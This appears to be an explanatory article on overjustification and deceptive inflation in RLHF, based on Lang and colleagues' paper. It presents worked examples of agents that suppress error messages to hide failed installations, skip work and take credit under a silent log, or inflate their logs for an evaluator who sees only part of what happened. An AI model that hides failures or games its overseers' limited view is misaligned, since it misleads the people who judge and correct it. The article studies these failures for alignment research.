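# Overjustification in reinforcement learning from human feedback

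## What overjustification means and the model behind it

Overjustification is a failure mode of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models and other AI systems on human judgments. People compare examples of a system's behaviour and pick the ones they prefer. A reward model learns to predict those choices, and the system then learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. A system that overjustifies gives up some real value so that the people judging it will see its good work. Lang, Foote and colleagues named the failure and defined it mathematically in *When Your AI Deceives You*, which they first posted in February 2024 and published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year. The paper is almost entirely theoretical.

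A doctoral student might spend an entire weekly meeting with a supervisor reporting past work. The report may be true and may impress the supervisor, but it leaves no time to plan what the student should do next. A student who had worked just as hard, but said little about it and used the meeting to plan, would have done better by the supervisor's own standards and might still have made a worse impression.

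### Learning from comparisons

The mathematical model begins with a system acting in an environment. At each step, the environment is in some state $s$, the system takes an action, and a new state follows, possibly with some randomness. The system chooses its actions using a rule called its policy, written $\pi$. Each episode ends after a fixed number of steps $T$ and produces a sequence of states, $\vec{s} = s_0, \ldots, s_T$.

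The evaluator is the human whose comparisons train the reward model. Some states are better than others in the evaluator's eyes, and a reward function $R$ gives each state a number accordingly. The true return $G$ of a sequence is the sum of its rewards,

$$G(\vec{s}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make later steps count for less. The true value $J$ of a policy is its average true return over the sequences that the policy produces:

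$$J(\pi) = \mathbf{E}_{\vec{s} \sim P^{\pi}}\left[G(\vec{s})\right].$$

$G$ covers everything the evaluator cares about, including any time wasted on long reports and any value they place on being kept informed. In overjustification, "too much" reporting therefore means too much by the evaluator's own standards.

Nobody can simply write $R$ down, so RLHF infers it from choices. The evaluator looks at two sequences and picks one. Lang and colleagues use the standard model of such choices, Boltzmann rationality, under which people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip, and slip more often when the options are close:

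$$P(\vec{s} \succ \vec{s}\,') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(G(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s}\,'))\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the evaluator prefers $\vec{s}$ to $\vec{s}\,'$. The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how reliable the evaluator is. With $\beta = 1$, the evaluator chooses each of two equally good sequences half the time. If one sequence is better by one unit, the evaluator chooses it about 73% of the time, and if it is better by three units, about 95% of the time.

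The slips are useful because their frequency depends on the difference between the two returns. The sigmoid is invertible, so a learner that knows how often $\vec{s}$ beats $\vec{s}\,'$ can calculate that difference. A 73% win rate, for example, means a gap of one unit. Comparing every sequence with one fixed reference therefore determines the whole return function up to an additive constant. The constant can't be recovered, since returns of 0 and 4 lead to the same choices as returns of 100 and 104, but it shifts the value of every policy equally and so doesn't change which policy is best. Skalse and colleagues proved this result in 2023. So if the evaluator sees everything and supplies enough comparisons, RLHF has the information it needs to find the policy that the evaluator would really want.

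### When the evaluator sees only part

Lang and colleagues change one assumption by giving the evaluator only an observation $O(s)$ of each state, while the policy still has access to the full state. Different states can produce the same observation. In their main examples, a software agent runs commands on a user's computer and the evaluator reads only the log file. In an earlier case, from 2017, human evaluators misread the movement of a simulated robot hand.

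An evaluator who has only observations must guess what lies behind them. After an observation sequence $\vec{o}$, the evaluator gives each possible sequence of events a probability $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$. Together these probabilities form a table, the belief matrix $B$, with a row for every observation sequence and a column for every sequence of events. The evaluator then judges what they saw by the return they expect, given those beliefs:

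$$(B \cdot G)(\vec{o}) = \sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s}).$$

The evaluator chooses by the same sigmoid rule as before, but with expected returns in place of true ones. The evaluator's standards are unchanged, and the model does not assume carelessness. The evaluator's beliefs $B$ can come from sound probabilistic reasoning or from a hunch, since the main results hold for any $B$.

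Now suppose that the learning algorithm knows nothing of this and treats each comparison as if the evaluator had seen everything. This is naive RLHF. It applies the same inverse as before to obtain a return function $\tilde{G}$:

$$\tilde{G}(\vec{s}) = \tilde{G}(\vec{s}\,') + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P(\vec{s} \succ \vec{s}\,')}{P(\vec{s}\,' \succ \vec{s})} = (B \cdot G)\big(\vec{O}(\vec{s})\big) + \text{constant}.$$

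The logarithm undoes the sigmoid and returns the gap between the two options as the evaluator perceived it. What naive RLHF learns, up to a constant, is therefore the apparent return, which is how good a sequence looks to someone with the evaluator's observations and beliefs. Its average over a policy's behaviour is the apparent value:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = (B \cdot G)\big(\vec{O}(\vec{s})\big), \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbf{E}_{\vec{s} \sim P^{\pi}}\left[G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})\right].$$

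Training then pushes the policy towards high $J_{\text{obs}}$. More data doesn't help, because further comparisons only pin down $G_{\text{obs}}$ more precisely.

The derivation assumes that each state produces one definite observation. If observations are partly random, the logarithm no longer cancels the sigmoid exactly. The derivation also lets the learner assign any return to each whole sequence, without requiring that return to be a sum of rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues concede that real people do not compute expected returns, and that in a complex environment people form beliefs about a few features of what happened and are unlikely to form them about complete sequences of states. They regard Boltzmann rationality as an optimistic assumption and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

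Apparent and true value are equal, $J_{\text{obs}} = J$, in the special case where the evaluator knows exactly which policy is at work, knows how the environment behaves and reasons perfectly from both. Such an evaluator can still misjudge a single episode, but the errors average out to zero. A supervisor who knew that a student always did the work would not need to be told about it. Evaluators of a system still in training lack this knowledge because the policy keeps changing and their beliefs about it do not automatically keep up.

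### Two errors

To use illustrative numbers for the doctoral student, suppose a week has a true return of 4 if the student runs an experiment and the meeting is spent on planning, and 0 if the student doesn't run the experiment. If the student runs it but spends the meeting reporting it, the lost planning lowers the return to 3. When the supervisor hears nothing about the experiment, they think there is a 25% chance that the student ran it. They therefore estimate the return of a week with no report as $0.25 \times 4 = 1$, whether or not the student ran the experiment.

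| What the student does | True return $G$ | Apparent return $G_{\text{obs}}$ | Overestimation $E^+$ | Underestimation $E^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the experiment, says nothing | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Runs it, spends the meeting reporting it | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs it, sends a one-line note | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Skips it, says nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Skips it, admits as much | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

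The last two columns measure how far appearance departs from the truth in each direction:

$$E^+(\vec{s}) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})\big), \qquad E^-(\vec{s}) = \max\big(0,\; G(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})\big).$$

For any sequence, at most one of the overestimation and underestimation errors is above zero. Averaging each error over the sequences a policy produces gives the policy's overestimation error $\overline{E}^+(\pi)$ and underestimation error $\overline{E}^-(\pi)$.

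Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the supervisor must choose between a hard worker who says nothing and a worker who reports at length. If the supervisor could see everything, they would choose the silent worker about 73% of the time. Going by what they hear, they choose the other worker about 88% of the time. The ranking flips even though the supervisor's values are the same and the report is true.

A policy can raise or lower either of its two errors, and the student example shows all four changes. The student raises the overestimation error by staying silent about a skipped experiment instead of admitting it, and lowers the error again by owning up. Dropping the one-line note raises the underestimation error because good work goes unseen, and reporting that work lowers it. For a given true value, a policy looks better when overestimation rises or underestimation falls, so training on appearances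 can favour either change. More overestimation leaves the evaluator worse informed about how well things went, while less underestimation leaves them better informed, which is ordinarily good. The one-line note removes the whole underestimation error without reducing real value, so it isn't a failure. The long report removes the same error but reduces real value by one unit.

### The exact definitions

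Lang and colleagues build that cost into the definition. A policy $\pi$ exhibits overjustification relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if both of these hold:

$$\overline{E}^-(\pi) < \overline{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the policy less than the one it is compared with, but the policy is worse. Typically, the policy either favours a less effective action because the evaluator can see it better, or uses more of some resource, such as time or the evaluator's attention, to provide information than the evaluator thinks the information is worth.

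The counterpart is deceptive inflation, which $\pi$ exhibits relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if

$$\overline{E}^+(\pi) > \overline{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) \geq J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the policy more than the reference policy, and the policy looks at least as good as the reference. For example, a system might manipulate experimental data out of sight so that it can show positive results later, or turn a camera away. The authors called this failure "deception" in the abstract of the paper's first version. The later, narrower name is better because they also define deception in general, as raising some error in the evaluator's beliefs while doing at least as well on some objective, and deceptive inflation is one case of it. Neither deceptive inflation nor overjustification requires intention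 on the system's part.

The second conditions of the two definitions are easy to confuse. Overjustification requires a loss of true value, whereas deceptive inflation requires only that apparent value not fall. A student who skips the experiment and says nothing has deceptively inflated their performance relative to one who admits skipping it, even though both weeks have a true value of 0.

Both definitions also compare policies, so a policy is overjustified only relative to another policy. The long report is overjustification relative to silent hard work, but not relative to skipping the experiment, which is even worse. The most important reference is the truly optimal policy, which is the one used in the paper's central theorem. By that theorem, whenever naive RLHF with definite observations produces a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy exhibits overjustification, deceptive inflation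 or both relative to the optimal one.

The definition of overjustification covers more than cases like the over-reporting student. It requires that underestimation and true value both fall, but the loss of value need not come from an effort to be seen. Compared with a student who runs the experiment and says nothing, one who skips it and says nothing lowers underestimation from 3 to 0, since no good work remains for the supervisor to miss, and lowers true value from 4 to 0. This counts as overjustification, and also as deceptive inflation, because overestimation rises from 0 to 1 while the apparent return stays at 1. Most people would say this student is slacking and getting the benefit of the doubt, not justifying the work excessively. A policy that meets the formal definition therefore may or may not be one that gives up value to make its work visible, and finding out requires looking at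 what the policy does.

### The borrowed name

In psychology, the overjustification effect is a loss of intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, after people receive an outside reward for doing it. Edward Deci reported in 1971 that paying college students could undermine their motivation for an activity they found interesting, and other researchers soon found similar effects in preschool children. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 studies. Rewards for taking part in a task reduced people's later willingness to choose it freely by 0.40 standard deviations, and rewards for doing it well reduced it by 0.28. Positive feedback increased it by 0.33. Some behaviourists disputed for decades that any undermining happens, and findings on whether rewards help or harm motivation remain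 divided, as described in *The role of rewards in motivation* (Bardach and Murayama).

Lang and colleagues call their term a "nod" to this effect, and the connection goes no further. Nothing in their model corresponds to intrinsic motivation. The policy has no prior enjoyment of its work that a reward could reduce, and $J$ measures what the evaluator values. The model also doesn't include withdrawing a reward to see whether the behaviour continues, which is how psychologists test for the effect. Praise is probably the closest thing in the psychological studies to an evaluator's approval, and it increased motivation in the analysis by Deci and colleagues. The psychological evidence has no bearing on whether RLHF produces overjustified policies, however that dispute is resolved.

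## Why training on partial observations rewards costly display

Naive RLHF pushes a policy towards high apparent value. If the resulting policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, the evaluator must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the best policy. Lang and colleagues prove this with a few lines of algebra, which also show why the evaluator can end up worse off even when its judgments become more accurate.

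### The proof

For any sequence of events, at most one of the two errors is above zero, and its size is the gap between the apparent and the true return. Therefore,

$$E^+(\vec{s}) - E^-(\vec{s}) = G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s}).$$

Averaging over the sequences that a policy produces gives the same identity for policies:

$$\overline{E}^+(\pi) - \overline{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

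Now suppose that a policy $\pi$ is worse than a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ but looks better, so that $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Writing out the identity for each policy, subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{\overline{E}^+(\pi) - \overline{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{rise in overestimation}} + \underbrace{\overline{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \overline{E}^-(\pi)}_{\text{fall in underestimation}} = \underbrace{J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{gain in apparent value}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J(\pi)}_{\text{loss of true value}}.$$

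Both terms on the right are positive, so at least one term on the left must be positive. If overestimation rises, $\pi$ exhibits deceptive inflation, because it also looks better than the reference. If underestimation falls, $\pi$ exhibits overjustification, because it is also worse than the reference. This result is Lemma D.2 of the paper.

The paper's central result, Theorem 4.5, applies the lemma to the policy that naive RLHF selects and a truly optimal policy. It assumes that each state produces one definite observation, so that naive RLHF selects for $J_{\text{obs}}$. It also assumes that the RLHF policy does not maximize true value and that the optimal policy does not maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$. The RLHF policy then has lower true value and higher apparent value than the optimal policy, so by the lemma it must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

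Lang's 2024 blog post *When Your AIs Deceive You* explains this more intuitively. If training starts from the truly optimal policy, it can raise apparent value relative to true value only by making sequences that the evaluator overrates more likely or sequences that they underrate less likely. Making underrated sequences less likely is harmless in itself, but some of them are the best sequences available.

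The theorem doesn't predict which of the two failures will occur, or that naive RLHF will go wrong in any particular environment. It also assumes that the learner fits the evaluator's choices faithfully. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) confirms, in a more general model of the evaluator's beliefs, that RLHF without safeguards would infer the apparent return. The paper also notes that weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, faces the same problem but relies on the learner's built-in tendencies to lead it to the true return.

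The lemma requires less than the theorem does. It needs only two policies, one of which is worse than the other but looks better. It doesn't depend on RLHF, so it also applies when a company releases whichever of two models its testers rate more highly. Lang and colleagues extend the theorem to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They rely on a 2023 result by Hejna and Sadigh, which implies that such methods also maximise a reward implicit in the evaluator's choices. If those choices are based on partial observations, the implicit reward is again the apparent one.

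Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the theorem as an inequality about net error, which is apparent value minus true value. From the truly best policy to the best-looking one, net error must rise by at least as much as true value falls. So a policy that gains only by reducing underestimation can't lose more true value than the underestimation it removes. Li and colleagues call the change in net error a "deceptive advantage", which fits deceptive inflation but not overjustification, because net error also rises when the evaluator stops overlooking good work without being deceived.

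### Long logs as proof of work

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a software agent that sets up a user's computer while the evaluator reads only the log. The agent has installed the programming language Python and can now install NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, with default or verbose logging, or skip it. With default logging, the installation adds a message to the log only if it fails. With verbose logging, a successful installation leaves a long record that the evaluator would rather not read.

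Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time ($p = 0.5$). Python is worth 1, but this doesn't affect the ranking because every option includes Python. NumPy is worth 5, and a long log after a success subtracts $r = 1$. A failed attempt subtracts 1, the figure implied by a threshold formula in the paper. The true value of default logging is then $1 + 0.5 \times 5 - 0.5 \times 1 = 3$.

A log that mentions only Python is ambiguous, since the agent may have installed NumPy quietly or not tried. The evaluator assigns probability $p_{\text{default}}$ to the quiet installation. A sceptical evaluator who sets this at 0.1 values the log at $1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.5$. Default logging produces this log half the time and a visible failure the other half. The failure is worth 0 in total, so the apparent value of default logging is 0.75.

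| What the agent does about NumPy | True value $J$ | $J_{\text{obs}}$ if $p_{\text{default}} = 0.1$ | $J_{\text{obs}}$ if $p_{\text{default}} = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs it with default logging | 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Installs it with verbose logging | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Skips it | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

With the sceptical evaluator, naive RLHF selects verbose logging. This is overjustification, because compared with default logging, underestimation falls from 2.25 to 0 and true value falls from 3 to 2.5. As the equation in the proof requires, the 2.25 fall in underestimation equals the 1.75 gain in apparent value plus the 0.5 loss of true value.

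The evaluator sees the long log, dislikes it and marks the agent down for it. Naive RLHF still selects verbose logging because the alternative is a silent log, which the evaluator takes as a sign that the agent probably did nothing. The penalty could rise from 1 to almost 3 before this changed, and by then the true value of verbose logging would have dropped to about 1.5, half that of default logging.

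More trust doesn't solve the problem. Lang and colleagues calculate that the behaviour switches when $p_{\text{default}}$ passes

$$q = \frac{p(6 - r) - 1}{5},$$

which is 0.3 with these numbers. Below 0.3 the agent writes verbose logs, and above 0.3 it skips NumPy and gets credit for work it hasn't done, which is deceptive inflation. At no level of trust does naive RLHF select default logging, the best option. A silent log is the best-looking result that default logging can produce, and skipping produces the same log every time with no risk of a visible failure.

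In the NumPy case, an evaluator who understood all this could in principle choose strategically instead of honestly, but they would have to rank a visible failure above a silent log. Lang and colleagues also construct an environment in which no strategy leads to the best action. That action usually produces an outcome that looks the same as the result of an inferior action, but occasionally produces one that looks different. If the evaluator rewards the usual observation, the inferior action scores higher because it produces that observation every time. If the evaluator rewards the other observation, the policy learns to produce that one directly.

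### A futile attempt as evidence of innocence

Lang and colleagues' other main example includes a case where the work itself is wasteful, unlike the NumPy example, where the agent does the right work but reports it wastefully. The agent has installed the drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip, which earns a reward of 1, and can try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on such chips. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log, but hiding a failure subtracts a further $r = 1$ by the evaluator's standards.

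Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success. An attempt is then worth $0.1 \times 10 - 0.9 \times 5 = -3.5$ on average, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But suppose the evaluator is suspicious, and thinks that when the log doesn't mention CUDA, there is a 90% chance ($p_{\text{hide}} = 0.9$) that the agent tried, failed and covered it up.

| What the agent does about CUDA | True value $J$ | Apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
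|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −4.4 |
| Attempts it with errors logged | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Attempts it with errors suppressed | −3.4 | −2.86 |

Naive RLHF selects attempting the installation with errors logged, even though the installation will probably fail. The agent gains only a log showing that it did not hide a failure, which Lang and colleagues call "quintessential overjustification behavior". True value falls from 1 to −2.5, while underestimation falls from 5.4 to 0.

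Here, too, no level of suspicion leads to the right policy. An attempt with errors suppressed produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better than stopping if it has any chance of success. When $p_{\text{hide}}$ is below $5/(5 + r)$, about 0.83 here, naive RLHF selects the hidden attempt. Above that level, the evaluator's suspicion makes hiding errors less attractive than an open attempt, and stopping less attractive still, so the agent switches to the open attempt. This replaces a deceptive policy with an overjustified one and raises true value by 0.9, though both policies are far worse than stopping.

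If an installation's chance of success is above one third, attempting it openly is the truly optimal policy, and training with a sufficiently suspicious evaluator produces that policy. But the same level of suspicion can also produce futile attempts at harder installations.

### Good luck and alibis

A policy can also accept a worse outcome to reveal something it did not cause. In the paper's Example D.6, an episode can begin in a good state or a bad one, and the policy doesn't control which. The evaluator can't tell the two states apart. After a good start, the best course is to go straight to a neutral final state, but the evaluator then sees exactly the same observations as after a bad start. The policy can instead pass through the bad state first, which delays the final state by a step and lets the evaluator infer that the episode began well.

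Suppose the good state is worth 10 and the bad state −1, and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. The direct route has a true return of 10, but an evaluator who thinks good and bad starts are equally likely values it at $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 4.5$. The detour has a true return of $10 - 0.9 = 9.1$, and its apparent return is the same because no other episode looks like it. Naive RLHF therefore trains the policy to take the detour, which lowers the true return by 0.9 to show the evaluator that the start was good. With different rewards, the policy learns to hide a bad start in the same environment, which is a form of deceptive inflation.

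In another of the paper's examples, the best policy goes directly to a rewarding final state and stays there, but the evaluator can't distinguish this from visiting a terrible state on the way. Naive RLHF instead selects a policy that detours through a worthless state the evaluator can identify. The detour loses one step's reward but shows the evaluator that the policy avoided the terrible state.

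### The simulation

Lang and colleagues checked the NumPy and CUDA calculations in a small simulation. They replaced the human with a synthetic evaluator that had fixed beliefs and followed the model's choice rule exactly. For each setting, they listed all 28 pairs of distinct sequences and calculated the probability that the evaluator would prefer each sequence in a pair. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting choices, to fit a reward for every state to those exact probabilities rather than to a sample of choices. They computed the best policy for the fitted rewards by value iteration, which finds the best action in each state by repeatedly updating estimates of future reward. In each setting, all ten training runs produced the same policy.

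| Example | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Truly optimal choice | Naive RLHF's choice | $\overline{E}^+$ | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | $p_{\text{hide}} = 0.5$ | Attempt, log errors | Attempt, suppress errors | 1.5 | Deceptive inflation |
| CUDA | 0.1 | $p_{\text{hide}} = 0.9$ | Stop | Attempt, log errors | 0 | Overjustification |
| NumPy | 0.5 | $p_{\text{default}} = 0.9$ | Default logging | Skip | 4.5 | Both |
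| NumPy | 0.5 | $p_{\text{default}} = 0.1$ | Default logging | Verbose logging | 0 | Overjustification |

In all four settings, naive RLHF missed the optimal policy and learned policies with no underestimation error. This is evidence that the algebra is right and that an ordinary fitting procedure finds the predicted policies. It isn't evidence about people or language models, because the simulation included neither and its settings were chosen from those where the theory predicted failure.

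The experiments also varied the penalties and the evaluator's beliefs to test whether the behaviour switched where the theory predicted. In the CUDA example, every result matched the prediction. In the NumPy example, four did not, and each time the agent wrote verbose logs when the theory predicted that it would skip NumPy.

The likely cause is that the theory simplifies by letting the learner assign any return to each whole sequence, whereas the simulated reward model had to compute every return by adding up rewards for individual states. Lang acknowledges in the blog post that such a model may be unable to represent the apparent return, but says the authors ignored this for convenience and don't expect it to change the basic picture.

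In the NumPy example, the apparent return can't be a sum of this kind. If the agent tries NumPy before installing Python and fails, the log looks worse by 1 than if it had done nothing. If it installs Python first and then fails at NumPy, the log looks worse by $1 + 5p_{\text{default}}$ than if it had stopped after Python, because the failure also loses the credit that a silent log would have earned. A model with a single reward for the failure state can't match both amounts, so its penalty falls between them. That penalty is too small for a failure after Python, which favours attempting the installation, and all four mismatches go in that direction. In the CUDA example the corresponding two amounts are equal, so the model can represent the apparent return exactly, and the theory matched perfectly. If this explanation is right, the theory slightly understates how often the simulated agent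 overjustifies.

### Overjustification with nothing on display

The setting with $p_{\text{default}} = 0.9$ exposes a weakness in the definition of overjustification. The agent skips NumPy, reveals nothing and benefits from the evaluator's trust, yet Lang and colleagues classify it as overjustifying as well as deceptively inflating. It meets both conditions for overjustification because, relative to default logging, its true value falls from 3 to 1 and its underestimation error falls from 0.25 to 0. The error falls because the agent, like the student who skips the experiment and keeps quiet, leaves no good work to underestimate.

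The equation in the proof shows more clearly than the classification how much each kind of error contributes. The errors shift in the agent's favour by 4.75 in total, of which 4.5 comes from increased overestimation and 0.25 from reduced underestimation. The policy is almost purely deceptive, and in their prose discussion of this case, Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation and don't mention overjustification. In the settings with verbose logs and the futile CUDA attempt, by contrast, the whole shift comes from reduced underestimation.

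If the definition also required that overestimation not rise, it would exclude the agent that skips NumPy, but it still wouldn't be limited to costly display. In another of the paper's examples, the evaluator can't tell the best action from a disastrous one, so the policy chooses a decent action that can be mistaken only for a slightly worse one. Suppose the best action is worth 10, the disaster −100, the decent action 6 and its lookalike 4, and the evaluator considers the members of each pair equally likely. The best action then has an apparent return of −45 and the decent one 5. Choosing the decent action reduces underestimation from 55 to 1 and true value from 10 to 6, with no overestimation. The policy meets the definition of overjustification by avoiding suspicion, even though the evaluator still can't tell whether it took the decent action or the slightly worse one.

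## How harmful it is and whether it has been observed

By definition, overjustification leaves the evaluator worse off, but the researchers who named it don't consider it especially dangerous. One of them, Scott Emmons, told Daniel Filan in a 2024 episode of the AXRP podcast, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, "I wouldn't necessarily classify overjustification as a new danger." He called it a trade-off between getting good results and knowing what is going on. Lang takes a similar view and welcomes better-informed evaluators unless informing them reduces value. In Lang's example, a child vacuums whichever rooms the parents are in. The parents see more of the cleaning, but the child cleans no more than before, and the parents have to put up with the noise wherever they are in the house.

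### A tax on caution

Filan suggested that overjustification is the downside of guarding against deception. An evaluator who suspects hidden failures will mark down any result that a dishonest agent could also have produced, so an honest agent has to sacrifice something to set itself apart. Emmons agreed that people could see this as a downside of wanting proof instead of trusting the AI blindly. He also pointed out that evaluators can't give correct feedback on work they never see, so a system that is still learning what people want may have to sacrifice something to show them some of its work.

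The mathematics supports this mild reading in one respect: a policy with no overestimation error is at least as good as the evaluator believes. In the NumPy example, the sceptical evaluator correctly values the agent that writes verbose logs at 2.5, but misses out on a further 0.5 that they didn't know they could have. The trusting evaluator believes their agent, which skips NumPy, is worth 5.5 when it is actually worth 1.

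Filan also liked the idea of an AI that makes an effort to keep people informed, since they could use what they learn to design its successor. The definition already accounts for some of this benefit, because $G$ includes any value the evaluator places on being informed. But it may leave out benefits to other people, such as the engineers who build the next model. Behaviour that counts as overjustification could therefore do more good than harm overall.

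Emmons went further and called the incentive to inform a "force for good" within RLHF that works against the incentive to deceive. However, naive RLHF rewards a policy for revealing successes that the evaluator would have missed, but penalises it for revealing failures that they would have missed. The evaluator may therefore learn nothing about what went wrong.

The harm may be more serious than the word "tax" suggests. In the example of the futile CUDA installation, true value falls from 1 to −2.5, so the agent loses more value by proving its innocence than the whole job was worth. The evaluator's ratings would not reveal such a loss. A developer who tracked ratings in the NumPy example would see the average rise from 0.75 with default logging to 2.5 with verbose logging, and would conclude that training had worked. To find the loss, someone would have to inspect the computers on which the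 agent had worked silently.

Overjustification learned through RLHF may be easy to remove. Researchers have undone the safety training of language models for very little money, and Emmons expected overjustification to be as easy to undo, though the team had not tested this. Emmons thought the underlying trade-off was more fundamental, because it arises whenever a system maximises people's estimate of how well it is doing.

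### How much to trust the agent

Which failure occurs depends partly on how sceptical the evaluator is, so Filan described the difficulty as one of finding an equilibrium, in which the evaluator's belief produces an agent that fits it. Emmons said the authors had considered "strategically choosing B", where B is the evaluator's rule for turning observations into beliefs. In this game, the evaluator first commits to B, and RLHF then returns the policy that looks best under it. The evaluator would choose B for the behaviour it leads to, whether or not the beliefs were accurate.

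This can work in some cases. Strong suspicion works for CUDA installations that are likely enough to succeed, but no level of trust leads to default logging in the NumPy example. Even where a good rule exists, the evaluator has to know the environment well enough to find it, and then judge by beliefs they may know to be false.

An alternative is for the evaluator to be right. Proposition D.1 of *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that apparent and true value are equal for the ideal evaluator, who knows the policy and the environment and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. If $B^{\pi}$ stands for that evaluator's beliefs, then

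$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \sum_{\vec{o}} P^{\pi}(\vec{o}) \sum_{\vec{s}} B^{\pi}(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}} G(\vec{s}) \sum_{\vec{o}} P^{\pi}(\vec{o})\, B^{\pi}(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o}) = \sum_{\vec{s}} P^{\pi}(\vec{s})\, G(\vec{s}) = J(\pi).$$

The first expression averages the evaluator's judgment over everything they might observe. The next changes the order of the sums, so that the inner sum averages the evaluator's beliefs about a sequence over all possible observations, which gives the probability that the policy produces that sequence. Even an evaluator who saw nothing would rate the policy correctly on average, by working out its expected return. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, and nothing else in the paper relies on them.

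The proposition requires the evaluator to rate identical logs differently depending on which policy produced them. In the NumPy example, if the evaluator knows that the agent always uses default logging, a silent log means a successful installation, worth 6 in total. Half of all attempts succeed and a failure is worth 0, so the evaluator correctly rates the policy at 3. If the evaluator knows that the agent always skips NumPy, the same silent log is worth 1. The evaluator has to make this distinction for every policy that training tries out, not just the final one.

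Without that knowledge, scepticism can sustain itself. An evaluator who gives a silent installation a probability of only 0.1 ends up with an agent that always writes verbose logs, so the evaluator never finds out whether their doubts were justified. Once the probability passes 0.3, the agent skips NumPy every time and the evaluator's trust is misplaced. Scepticism is the only stable belief in this example, and it makes the outcome half a unit worse on average.

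Emmons pointed out that problems can arise even with a well-calibrated evaluator if they can't see enough. A robot might wash the dishes in a room without a camera and then carry out a clean porcelain plate to prove it, which wastes time and risks breaking the plate. This is consistent with Proposition D.1, because the evaluator may be right about how often robots in general wash the dishes without knowing whether this one did.

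### Signals and proof

Overjustification reminded Filan of costly signalling in economics, in which someone bears a cost to demonstrate a quality that others can't see. Emmons said the authors hadn't had this in mind, but he thought the two ideas were similar, except that in economics the sender of the signal bears the cost. In Emmons's example of overjustification, a child cleaning the house takes a longer route through the living room so that the parents, who are watching television, will see the broom. The parents bear the cost, since the cleaning takes longer and the child interrupts their programme.

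The verbose log also differs from a costly signal in why it is convincing. A costly signal is convincing because it is hard to send. In the NumPy example, the log is convincing because only a successful installation can produce it, so it would be just as convincing if it were one line long. The broom is weaker evidence than either, because a child who had cleaned nothing could also carry it through the living room. Making a costly signal easier to send can destroy its meaning, but shortening the log would remove the loss and leave the evidence intact, so the harm is avoidable.

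In the NumPy example, the agent bears part of the loss from a verbose log, because the evaluator deducts a point for its length. Even so, after a successful installation the evaluator estimates a return of 5 from a verbose log and 1.5 from a silent one, so the agent gains 3.5 in estimated return by revealing its success, while the true return falls from 6 to 5. NumPy is worth the same whether or not the evaluator believes that the agent installed it, so the agent's gain comes entirely from being believed. Training on the evaluator's estimates treats that gain as if it were real.

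### What would count as evidence

Lang connects the theory to quantities that experimenters often measure. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and an evaluator accepts or rejects each answer. The overestimation error is then the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted (false positives), and the underestimation error is the share that are correct but rejected (false negatives). If training raises approval without changing accuracy, the evaluator must accept more of the wrong answers, reject fewer of the correct ones, or both.

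To show overjustification, a study would have to find that both true value and false negatives fell. If true value falls because accuracy drops, false negatives can fall just because there are fewer correct answers to reject, so a convincing study would also report the proportion of correct answers that evaluators reject. It would also need to account for drawbacks such as longer reading time, because a correct answer can still waste the evaluator's time.

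An AI that reports a great deal may be reporting the right amount, so extensive reporting is only weak evidence of overjustification. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) analyses a model in which a person and an AI share the same goal but only the person knows exactly what it is. In that model, revealing error messages can be part of the best solution.

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 turned up no study that shows both lower underestimation and lower true value after RLHF. The available evidence from language models is indirect.

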